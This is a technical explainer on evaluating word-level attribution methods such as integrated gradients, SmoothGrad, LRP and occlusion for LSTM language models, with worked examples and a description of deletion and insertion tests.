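# Evaluating word-level attribution methods for recurrent language models

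## Recurrent language models and scores for words

Word attribution techniques explain single predictions of a language model. An attribution method takes a trained model, a text and one prediction, and gives each word a score for how much it contributed to that prediction. Researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap, with darker shading for higher scores. The main use is debugging. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites the example of film-review classifiers that learned to ignore most of a review whenever it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". Good word scores would expose this kind of shortcut, which accuracy on an ordinary test set does not reveal.

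A recurrent language model reads text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, updates a fixed-size state, and predicts the next token from that state. The best-known type is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Most experiments that evaluate word scores on recurrent models used LSTMs and date from 2016 to 2022. The QRNN, which is closely related to the LSTM, and the later Mamba are also recurrent.

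### The LSTM and its output layer

An LSTM first replaces each word by its embedding, a learned vector $x_t$. It then carries two vectors from word to word: the cell state $c_t$, which works as a memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, which goes on to the rest of the network. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, write one step as

$$
\begin{aligned}
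f_t &= \sigma(U_f x_t + W_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(U_i x_t + W_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o x_t + W_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
g_t &= \tanh(U_g x_t + W_g h_{t-1} + b_g) \\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} \\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ hold the learned weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ control what fraction of a value passes through. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ is added to it, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result reaches the hidden state. A gate very near 0 or 1 is called saturated. Its derivative is then close to zero, which causes problems for any gradient-based method.

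After the last word, at position $T$, a linear layer turns the hidden state into one number per word of the vocabulary, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$z = V h_T + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Models used in practice stack several such layers. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) examines an LSTM with three layers, 400-dimensional embeddings and 162 million parameters.

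A sentiment classifier keeps the recurrence of a language model, but its last layer has one row per class instead of one per vocabulary word. The classifier of Arras and colleagues has five classes, from very negative to very positive. It is also bidirectional: one LSTM reads the sentence forwards, another reads it backwards, and the output layer receives their final hidden states side by side. The difference matters considerably for attribution because the classifier chooses once among five classes after reading the complete sentence, while the language model chooses among tens of thousands of words at every position, using only the preceding words.

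### What exactly is the score explaining?

Computing a gradient or a difference requires a single number, the target score, written $s$ below. For the prediction of word $k$, the obvious candidates are the logit $z_k$, the probability $p_k$ and its logarithm $\log p_k$, and the three are not interchangeable.

Two words can rank in a different order depending on whether their scores measure changes in the logit or in the probability. Suppose an invented model has a vocabulary of only two verbs, "are" and "is". After the words "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the logit is 5 for "are" and 3 for "is", which gives "are" a probability of 0.88. Deleting "wanting" lowers both logits by 1, while deleting "companies" brings both to 4.5. Measured by the drop in the logit of "are", "wanting" scores 1 and "companies" scores 0.5. Measured by the drop in probability, "wanting" scores 0 and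 "companies" scores 0.38. The log-probability gives the same order as the probability, with scores of 0 and 0.57.

The same thing happens with gradients. Differentiating the softmax, as Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, do, gives

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x} = p_k\Big(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{p_k}\,\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x}$$

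The logit gradient is only the first term inside the bracket. The subtracted sum removes any effect that raises all logits equally, since such an effect doesn't change the prediction. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by $p_k$. This factor is the same for every word in a text, so it doesn't change the order of their scores. It can change the order for methods that average gradients over several versions of the input, such as integrated gradients (IG), because $p_k$ differs between versions.

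Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing the probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on an image classifier, where the change badly distorted heatmaps based on logits but left those based on probabilities unchanged. Ordinary training does not introduce this kind of manipulation, and the logit gradients of ordinary networks look orderly. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that this is because the logits also encode how typical an input is of its class, and their image experiments support the idea. If so, a logit gradient partly reflects this typicality and not only the network's decision.

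Probabilities also have a weakness, because their gradient nearly vanishes when the model is almost certain and $p_k$ is close to 1. Lerma and Lucas therefore allow logits for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, though they recommend probabilities in general, especially for path methods like IG. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), however, found that path methods did better when they explained logits. Both works concern images, and *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) still calls the choice between logits and probabilities debated. In 2021, Bastings and colleagues knew of no earlier measurement of how this choice affects attributions for text. A reader comparing two sets of word scores should at least check that both explain the same quantity.

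Next-word prediction adds another problem, because predicting a single word involves its part of speech, number, tense and meaning all at once. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, a transformer model, continues with "barking". Gradient scores for "barking" alone tend to concentrate on the last word, "from", which indicates little more than that a verb in "-ing" should follow. Yin and Neubig instead explain the difference between the model's outputs for two candidates. "Dog" stands out when "barking" is compared with "crying", and "stop" stands out when it is compared with "walking". Subtracting one logit from the other also cancels anything added to both, so the manipulation that Srinivas and Fleuret describe cannot affect the result.

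### From embedding dimensions to one number per word

The gradient of $s$ at a word's embedding, $\nabla_{x_t} s$, is a vector with as many entries as the embedding, so Ding and Koehn's LSTM yields 400 numbers for every word. A heatmap needs one number per word, and the table shows the usual ways to get it from the gradient, using an invented three-dimensional example in which the gradient is (0.4, −0.3, 0.1) and the embedding is (−1, 1, 0).

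| Reduction | Formula | Value in the example | Keeps a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (or mean) of the entries | $\sum_d \partial s/\partial x_{t,d}$ | 0.2 | yes |
| L1 norm | $\sum_d \lvert\partial s/\partial x_{t,d}\rvert$ | 0.8 | no |
| L2 norm | $\sqrt{\sum_d (\partial s/\partial x_{t,d})^2}$ | 0.51 | no |
| Dot product with the embedding | $\nabla_{x_t} s \cdot x_t$ | −0.7 | yes |

The plain sum is signed and estimates how $s$ would change if every coordinate of the embedding increased by the same amount, but no word corresponds to that direction. The norms measure what Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call sensitivity, which is how strongly a change at this position affects the output, regardless of the word there. The dot product takes the actual word into account and estimates its contribution, which they call saliency.

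A score computed as a norm can't be negative, so it can't show that a word is evidence against the prediction. In "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the plural "companies" supports the verb "are", while the singular names "U.S." and "Europe" support "is". Ding and Koehn want the two names to receive negative scores for "are". Arras and colleagues point out that the words with the lowest norms are those that hardly matter, such as stop words, rather than those that contradict the decision.

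The harm from discarding the sign is less clear in practice than in theory. Ding and Koehn tested whether the highest-scored noun in a sentence matched the predicted verb in number. With SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input), the dot product passed on 78% of newspaper sentences for their LSTM and a vector norm on 54%. With the plain gradient, the dot product passed on 45% and the norm on 68%. They describe the two methods as comparable for the plain gradient, but on the LSTM the norm passed more often on all four of their datasets. A signed score can evidently be worse than an unsigned one when the gradient is noisy.

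### Gradient × input, occlusion and LRP

Three methods turn up again and again as rivals to IG and SmoothGrad. Gradient × input is the dot product from the table:

$$R_t = \nabla_{x_t} s \cdot x_t$$

Gradient attribution requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. Because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the input, it can miss a word whose influence passes through a saturated gate.

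Occlusion skips the gradient and makes the change:

$$R_t = s(x_1,\dots,x_T) - s(x_1,\dots,x_T \text{ with } x_t = 0)$$

Gradient × input is a linear estimate of this difference. A variant of occlusion called omission deletes the word, shortening the sequence, instead of replacing it with a zero vector. Occlusion and omission both require an extra run of the model for every word, which takes a lot of computation on long texts. Arras and colleagues compute two versions of occlusion, one with the class logit as $s$ and one with the class probability.

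Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the target score at the output and hands it back layer by layer until it reaches the embeddings. In a linear layer $u_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$, each input receives a share in proportion to what it put in:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{u_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(u_j)}\, R_j$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs contributed 3 and −1 to a sum of 2, and that sum has a relevance of 4, the inputs receive relevances of 6 and −2 (ignoring $\epsilon$). Activation functions such as tanh pass relevance through unchanged.

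An LSTM also multiplies gates by signals, as in $i_t \odot g_t$, and here the linear rule gives no guidance. The variant that Arras and colleagues favour assigns everything to the signal:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad R_{\text{signal}} = R_{\text{product}}$$

The gate still matters indirectly, because its value affected the size of the product. Other variants split the relevance between the two factors equally or proportionally. A word's score is the sum of the relevance over its embedding dimensions, and the scores of all words add up to the target score, apart from what the biases and $\epsilon$ absorb. Arras and colleagues argue that LRP and gradient × input are different methods for LSTMs, though some papers treat them as the same. The two coincide only when $\epsilon = 0$ and the network's only nonlinearities are ReLU (which replaces negative values by zero) and max pooling.

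Their sentiment classifier provides an example of signed scores. They averaged LRP scores over 213 two-word phrases like "not good" that the classifier had labelled negative. With "negative" as the target class, the average score was 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Those two numbers match what any English speaker would say about "not good". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against treating this kind of match as evidence for a method. They distinguish plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction), and an explanation can have either without the other.

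Bastings and colleagues trained an LSTM after inserting artificial tokens into some of the training texts. In those texts, the token alone determined whether the label was positive or negative. The LSTM classified new texts of this kind with at least 99.8% accuracy, while one trained on the original data was right half the time, no better than guessing, so the first LSTM must rely on the token. If a review of a dull film contained the token for "negative", a heatmap that shaded "dull" and "lifeless" but not the token would look right to readers but would be wrong about the model.

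People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg remark that if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Human annotations of the "important" words are not a valid test either, because they record how a person would decide, and a faithful explanation has to cover the model's mistakes as well. Even if users work better with the heatmaps, that does not show that the heatmaps are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that shades random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the heatmaps contain nothing about its reasons.

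Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a network trained on real text, and the methods disagree enough for this to matter. In one film-review sentence that Bastings and colleagues ran through BERT, a transformer classifier, the L2 norm of the gradient ranked "eastwood" as the most important token, gradient × input ranked it last, and IG put it in the middle. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An odd-looking heatmap is also hard to interpret because, as Arras and colleagues note, the method may have misrepresented the classifier, or the classifier may have made an error that the method shows correctly.

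Only indirect tests remain, and each rests on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three such assumptions behind existing tests. Some tests assume that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way and should therefore get the same explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret's argument implies that logit gradients fail this standard. Other tests assume that similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. Deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore words in the order of their scores, assume that some words matter more than others and that each contributes independently. The phrase "not good" casts doubt on independence, since the effect of "good" on the prediction depends on the word before it.

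Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail such tests in some cases and called for measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as pass or fail. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) moves in that direction by requiring, among other things, that scores predict the effect of specified interventions, such as masking a token, within a stated tolerance. The field has not settled on a standard. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

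## How integrated gradients and SmoothGrad score words in an LSTM

A word can strongly affect a prediction and still have a gradient close to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, give an example from an LSTM language model trained on the Penn Treebank. After "the shareholders claimed more", the LSTM gave "than" a probability of 0.53 as the next word. The table shows the scores from the plain gradient and from integrated gradients (IG), which the paper introduced.

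| | the | shareholders | claimed | more | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.0007 | −0.0021 | 0.0054 | −0.0009 | 0.0031 |
| IG | −0.1814 | −0.1363 | 0.1890 | 0.6609 | 0.5322 |

"Than" often follows "more" in English, but the gradient score of "more" is slightly negative. Integrated gradients (IG) attributes most of the prediction to "more", and the four IG scores add up to almost exactly the probability of "than".

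Sundararajan and colleagues blame saturation of the network as a whole. They took 20 random passages from the test data, gave the LSTM the first ten words of each, and multiplied all ten embeddings by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. In all but one passage, the probability of the next word started near zero at $\alpha = 0$, varied in between, and flattened near $\alpha = 1$. The gradient at the real input, where $\alpha = 1$, reflects only the flat end of this curve.

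In the other example, the company name "ual" occurs twice in a sentence. The LSTM gave the second "ual" a probability of only 0.0062. IG scored the first "ual" highest by a wide margin, while the plain gradient gave tiny scores of similar size to several words and ranked "after" first. The gradient scores are small partly for a reason unrelated to saturation, which is that the gradient of a probability contains the probability itself as a factor.

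The paper reports LSTM word scores for only these two sentences. The quantitative tests covered an image classifier, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that they otherwise relied on "eyeballing", which they call "prone to interpretation and cherry-picking". The first example supports IG because its scores agree with English usage, which is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. The 20 curves are better evidence because they record what the model did, but they show only that the plain gradient misses something, not that IG divides the credit correctly.

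### Averaging gradients along a path

IG compares the real input $x$ with a reference input $x'$ that stands for "no text". It moves from $x'$ to $x$ in a straight line, averages the gradient over the points on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of embedding dimension $d$ of word $t$ as

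$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d} = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

where $s$ is the target score. Summing over the dimensions gives the word's score, $R_t = \sum_d \mathrm{IG}_{t,d}$. A computer replaces the integral by a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d} \approx (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

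With $m = 1$ and a reference input of zero, this is gradient × input.

The scores of all words add up to the change in the target score, a property called completeness:

$$\sum_t R_t = s(x) - s(x')$$

The proof uses the chain rule. The rate at which $s$ changes along the path is the sum, over all words and dimensions, of $(x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d})$ times the corresponding component of the gradient at that point. Integrating both sides from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ shows that the total change in $s$ equals the sum of the IG scores.

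A small function shows how integrated gradients (IG) handles saturation. Let $f = \tanh(2a + 2b)$, with two "words" $a = b = 1$. The output is $\tanh(4) = 0.999$, where the curve is almost flat. The gradient for each input is 0.0027, so gradient × input gives scores that sum to about 0.005, although the two inputs together raised the output from 0 to 0.999. Along the straight path from $a = b = 0$ to $a = b = 1$, the gradient for each input is 2 at the start, 0.14 halfway and 0.0027 at the end. IG multiplies the average gradient, about 0.5, by the input's change of 1, so each input scores about 0.5 and the scores sum to 0.999.

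The number of steps matters because most of the change happens early on the path. In this example, the approximate scores sum to 0.90 with 20 steps and 0.98 with 100. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they recommend checking the sum and adding steps if needed. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for an LSTM translation system, which they describe as highly nonlinear. Ding and Koehn used 100 for their LSTM language model.

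Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. If the path first raises $a$ from 0 to 1 and then $b$, $a$ receives 0.964 and $b$ receives 0.035, and these scores also satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to inputs with equal values and interchangeable roles. Sarpong and Commey count several such proofs in favour of IG but point out that each is limited to kinds of method and path chosen in advance.

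Some reasonable methods also fall outside the class. For the function $\min(a, b)$ with $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and a reference of zero, IG gives all the credit to $a$. The Shapley value from game theory, which restores the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

### Which input counts as empty?

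IG scores explain the difference between $s(x)$ and $s(x')$, so changing the reference input $x'$ changes what they explain. Sundararajan and colleagues want a reference input that carries no signal and has a target score near zero. For text, they recommend setting the embeddings to zero, even though no text corresponds to that input. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding is the extreme case of an unimportant word. In the translation system, they zeroed every embedding except those of the start and end markers.

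An LSTM still makes a prediction when every embedding is zero, because its gates and output layer have biases. This explains why, in one of the 20 Penn Treebank curves, the probability of the next word was already above zero at $\alpha = 0$. That next word was the symbol that stands for all words outside the vocabulary. IG's word scores account only for the change from this starting probability. The problem is more general with logits, since a word's logit need not be near zero when every embedding is zero.

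Another common choice is the embedding of the padding token, which is added to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that this embedding is untrained and could lie close to some words and far from others. Enguehard prefers the mask token, which replaces hidden words during the training of models such as BERT. In a sentiment classifier based on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, masking the 20% of words that IG scored highest lowered the predicted class's probability by an average of 0.25 with padding as the reference and 0.45 with the mask token (a larger drop is better).

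This remedy is not available for an ordinary recurrent language model, which is trained to predict the next word without mask tokens. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* makes the same point about autoregressive models in general, which predict each token from the ones before it. They have no trained state that represents the absence of information, and zero and padding embeddings are both out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in their training data.

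Papers therefore use different reference inputs. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) replaces the user's text with padding tokens, or with the end-of-sequence token if the model has no padding token, and keeps the template and special tokens unchanged. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) treats the reference as a setting to tune and compares zero, mask, padding and the mean of all input embeddings.

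Reports on how well IG works are just as mixed. Bastings and colleagues warn that it may give "very poor results" for text models. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses word scores to steer large language models, found IG more reliable than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) started from an all-zero reference and concluded that IG performs poorly for large language models because the path leaves the training distribution. But it also reduced each word's IG vector to its L2 norm, which discards the sign and breaks completeness, so its conclusion does not apply directly to the summed scores described here.

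### Points between words

A vocabulary is a finite set of points in the embedding space, so there is usually no word halfway between the embedding of "good" and the reference, and the model has never processed such a vector. Sundararajan et al. (2016) speculated that scaled-down inputs are still informative because networks consist of ReLU units, most of which switch on somewhere along the path. They thought a similar argument held for pooling and softmax, but they did not extend it to LSTM gates.

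Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, doubt that gradients at such points are faithful and bend the path so that it passes close to real words. Discretized IG starts at the embedding of the actual word and searches its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an "anchor" word. Every coordinate must move towards the reference without turning back, so the method adjusts any coordinate of the anchor that breaks this rule. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and another picks the one with the most coordinates that already follow the rule.

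For DistilBERT on short film-review sentences, the average distance from a point on the path to the nearest word was 0.34 with IG and 0.23 with Discretized IG. Sanyal and Ren report that Discretized IG beat IG and three other methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The search for neighbours may contribute little to this advantage. On longer film reviews, they measured the change in the log-probability of DistilBERT's prediction after replacing the top-scoring 20% of words with padding (lower is better). IG scored −0.45, Discretized IG −0.88, and a version of Discretized IG that chose anchors at random from the whole vocabulary −0.83.

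Discretized IG is complete in theory, but adding steps makes its path longer instead of finer and increases the error. Sanyal and Ren instead insert midpoints between neighbouring points on a finished path. Three rounds of this reduced the error from 4.9% to 1.9% but slightly worsened the log-probability score.

Their comparison used padding as the reference. When Enguehard repeated it with the mask token, plain IG produced larger drops in probability than Discretized IG in all nine combinations. For these models, a trained reference input evidently mattered more than staying close to real words. Aghababaei and colleagues excluded Discretized IG from their comparison because of its computational demands and because it gave no consistent gain on RoBERTa, another relative of BERT.

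Enguehard sees a different problem with the path. IG moves all words at once, so the half-faded words can combine into a sentence with a different meaning. Sequential IG moves one word and keeps the others fixed. If $\bar{x}^{t}$ is the text with only word $t$ masked, the score is

$$\mathrm{SIG}_{t,d} = (x_{t,d} - \bar{x}^{t}_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(\bar{x}^{t} + \alpha (x - \bar{x}^{t})\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

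The method then sums over dimensions and divides all word scores by a common factor. It gave larger drops in probability than plain IG in seven of the nine combinations.

Completeness now holds separately for each word, so before the division, the score of word $t$ equals $s(x) - s(\bar{x}^{t})$. This is the occlusion score with a mask token as the replacement. Apart from numerical error, Sequential IG therefore ranks words in the same order as occlusion, which requires less computation and no gradients. Enguehard's comparison does not include occlusion, so Sequential IG's advantage over IG may come entirely from changing one word at a time rather than from the integral.

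Sequential IG also shares a weakness with occlusion. In the tanh example, with zero in place of the mask, removing $a$ lowers the output only from 0.999 to 0.964 because $b$ alone nearly saturates the function. Each input receives 0.035, and the sum is 0.071. Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2016 that removing one feature can change the output a little or a lot, depending on whether the other features can compensate. Plain IG avoids the problem here because it reduces both inputs together.

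Sequential IG needs more computation as the text gets longer, since every word needs its own path. At about 25 words per sentence, ten steps per word take as much computation as 250 steps of IG. Enguehard found that Sequential IG did better than IG on BERT with computation held equal, with an average drop of 0.373 against 0.352. For 2,000 longer reviews, it took about five days on one graphics card. Enguehard suggests a version for autoregressive models but tested only BERT and its relatives, as did Sanyal and Ren, so both sets of results provide little evidence about LSTMs.

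### Averaging gradients over noise

SmoothGrad needs no reference input. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, developed it for image classifiers, whose gradient heatmaps often look speckled. They moved an image along a very short line, so short that the two ends looked identical to a person and the predicted class never changed, and found that the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply on the way. A local average should therefore be more meaningful than the gradient at one point. For text, the method adds random noise to the embeddings and averages:

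$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{x_t} s\big(x + \varepsilon^{(i)}\big), \qquad \varepsilon^{(i)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Each $\varepsilon^{(i)}$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise for every dimension of every word, $n$ is the number of draws, and the noise scale $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. With $\sigma = 0$, the result is the plain gradient.

Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the heatmaps beyond 50 draws. The noise scale is harder to choose. Judging by eye, they preferred a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and noted that the ideal level depends on the image. Embeddings have no fixed range, so Ding and Koehn set the variance $\sigma^2$ to 0.15 times the L2 norm of the embedding matrix and used 30 draws, after checking these settings on a small development set. Their rule does not adapt fully to the scale of the embeddings, because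 doubling every embedding would double $\sigma^2$ but raise $\sigma$ by only 41%, making the noise weaker relative to the embeddings.

*Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) used SmoothGrad to match the words of a German sentence to their English translations in a transformer model. Without noise, "wir" had a very low score for its translation "we", but a suitable amount of noise made the two the most likely match. Too little noise left the noisy copies too close to the original to provide new information, while too much made the matches almost random.

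SmoothGrad has an exact interpretation. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) proves that, on average over the noise, it equals the gradient of a blurred version of the target score, in which each value is a Gaussian-weighted average over the surrounding inputs. It therefore describes the blurred function accurately, and describes the model itself only to the extent that blurring leaves the relevant behaviour intact. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) writes the result as the plain gradient plus a series of higher derivatives. In one dimension, the first terms are

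$$\bar{g} \approx s'(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, s'''(x) + \dots$$

The added terms grow with the noise, so $\sigma$ controls how much of the score comes from the model's behaviour elsewhere.

As with the plain gradient, the dot product with the embedding, $R_t = \bar{g}_t \cdot x_t$, gives one number per word. Smilkov and colleagues note for pixels that in a linear model this product is exactly what each input adds to the output, but that an input of zero always scores zero. If black is coded as zero, the scores would never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises it.

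Even with this multiplication, SmoothGrad is not complete. In the tanh example, suppose the noise consists of two mirrored draws, one shifting both inputs by −1 and the other shifting both by +1. The first moves the inputs to (0, 0), where the gradient for each input is 2, and the second moves them to (2, 2), where it is almost zero. The average gradient is about 1.0 per input, so the scores sum to 2, twice the actual change in the output. The table compares this result with the other methods and with SmoothGrad using many independent Gaussian draws.

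| Method | Score per input | Sum (actual change: 0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| IG from zero | 0.500 | 0.999 |
| Sequential IG before division, or occlusion, with zero as replacement | 0.035 | 0.071 |
| SmoothGrad × input, two mirrored draws | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| SmoothGrad × input, many independent draws with σ = 1 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

The sum of the SmoothGrad scores depends on the noise, and there is no check like the one for IG to reveal a bad noise setting. The order of operations also matters. Multiplying each gradient by its own noisy input before averaging would give almost zero in the mirrored example, because the large gradient occurs where both inputs are 0. These problems don't necessarily change the ranking of words, and in this example every method gives the two inputs equal scores, but a SmoothGrad score of 0.4 does not mean that a word contributed 0.4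 to the target score.

### What the noise does inside an LSTM

Noise in an embedding reaches every gate. In the forget gate, noise $\varepsilon_t$ shifts the sum inside the sigmoid by $U_f \varepsilon_t$. Suppose this sum is 4, which makes the gate 0.982 and its derivative 0.018. A shift of −2 raises the derivative to 0.105, and a shift of +2 lowers it to 0.002. The average of these two derivatives is 0.054, three times the original. The noise thus moves a saturated gate back into its sensitive range often enough for its gradient to show up in the average. If a gate starts in the middle of its range, where the derivative is highest, any shift lowers the derivative.

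The same noise weakens the LSTM's memory. The cell state passes from word to word through the forget gates, so an early word's direct influence on the final cell state is proportional to the product of all later forget gates. If every gate is 0.982, 40% of the influence remains after 50 steps. The shifts of ±2 reduce the average gate to 0.939, and if the shifts at different steps are independent, only 4% remains on average. This calculation ignores the routes through the hidden state, but it shows that noise that reveals a saturated gate can also hide the influence of a distant word.

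Errors also accumulate in the cell state, because each noisy word adds a deviation and a forget gate close to 1 keeps earlier deviations at almost full size. If the deviations are independent and equally large, their combined size grows with the square root of the number of words, so after 100 words it is ten times that of a single deviation. With a forget gate of 0.9, it levels off at about 2.3 times that of a single deviation. The gates at the next word receive both that word's noise and, through $h_{t-1}$, the accumulated deviations. A noise scale that suits short sentences may therefore be too strong for long documents.

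Ding and Koehn suspect that recurrence weakens gradients over many time steps even without added noise. They suggest this is why the scores for their LSTM and QRNN fell further behind a transformer's on documents of several hundred words. They did not vary the noise with text length. On these documents, SmoothGrad did better than IG for the LSTM but worse for the QRNN, so the loss of distant words does not determine which method does better.

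## How deletion and insertion tests are computed

If a word matters to a prediction, removing it should change the prediction. Occlusion applies this idea to one word at a time, while deletion and insertion tests apply it to a complete ranking of the words. A deletion test removes words in order, starting with the highest attribution score. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores words in the same order. Both record the model's score for the target after each step. Because these tests compare the ranking with the model's behaviour, they are meant to measure faithfulness rather than plausibility.

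### From flipped pixels to deleted words

The tests began with images of handwritten digits. In 2015, Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and checked its scores by flipping black pixels to white and white pixels to black. In one experiment, they took images of a 3, computed scores for the incorrect class, 8, and flipped the pixels with negative scores, starting with the most negative. The output for 3 fell sharply, and partway through, the classifier began to classify the image as an 8. The pixels with negative scores had evidently been evidence against an 8. Turning a 4 into a 9 worked less well. The flips produced a noisy blob on top of a stick, and the output for 9 rose only moderately.

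In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the method to colour photographs, whose pixels have no opposite value to flip to, by altering one region after another. On three large image collections, LRP ranked the regions better than a gradient method and deconvolution did.

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, adapted the test to text. Their classifier was a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with 80% accuracy. To delete a word, they set its embedding to zero, so the text kept its length. They used 4,963 test documents of at least 100 words and always computed the word scores for the document's true topic. They tracked accuracy as they deleted words, and it fell when they worked from the highest score down in correctly classified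 documents and rose when they worked from the lowest score up in misclassified ones.

LRP did better than the squared gradient norm in both experiments. In the second, deleting the words with the smallest gradient norms affected accuracy less than deleting random words. This is expected, since the norm is unsigned and LRP scores are signed.

In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed deletion and insertion tests for image classifiers. They plotted the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed or restored, and scored the pixel ranking by the area under the curve. A good ranking has a small deletion area and a large insertion area. They wanted the tests to replace comparisons between heatmaps and hand-drawn boxes around objects, because those comparisons penalise a heatmap for correctly showing that a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it.

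### The algorithm

Suppose a text has $n$ words. Let $N$ stand for all of them, $S_k$ for the $k$ words with the highest scores, and $v(S)$ for the target score when only the words in $S$ are present. The tests then run as follows:

1. Choose the target score, for example the probability of the predicted class or next word. Keep that class or word fixed throughout, even if the model later prefers another one.
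2. Score all the words and sort them from highest to lowest.
3. For the deletion test, compute $d_k = v(N \setminus S_k)$ for $k = 0, 1, \dots, n$.
4. For the insertion test, compute $i_k = v(S_k)$ for the same values of $k$. The restored words keep their original order in the text.
5. Compute the area under each curve, then average the areas over many texts.

With steps of one word, the usual trapezoid rule gives the deletion area as

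$$A_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{d_0 + d_n}{2} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} d_k\Big)$$

and the insertion area has the same form with $i_k$ in place of $d_k$. Every ranking of the same text shares the two end points, the full text and the empty input, so only the values in between can differ. If the target score is a probability, the area lies between 0 and 1.

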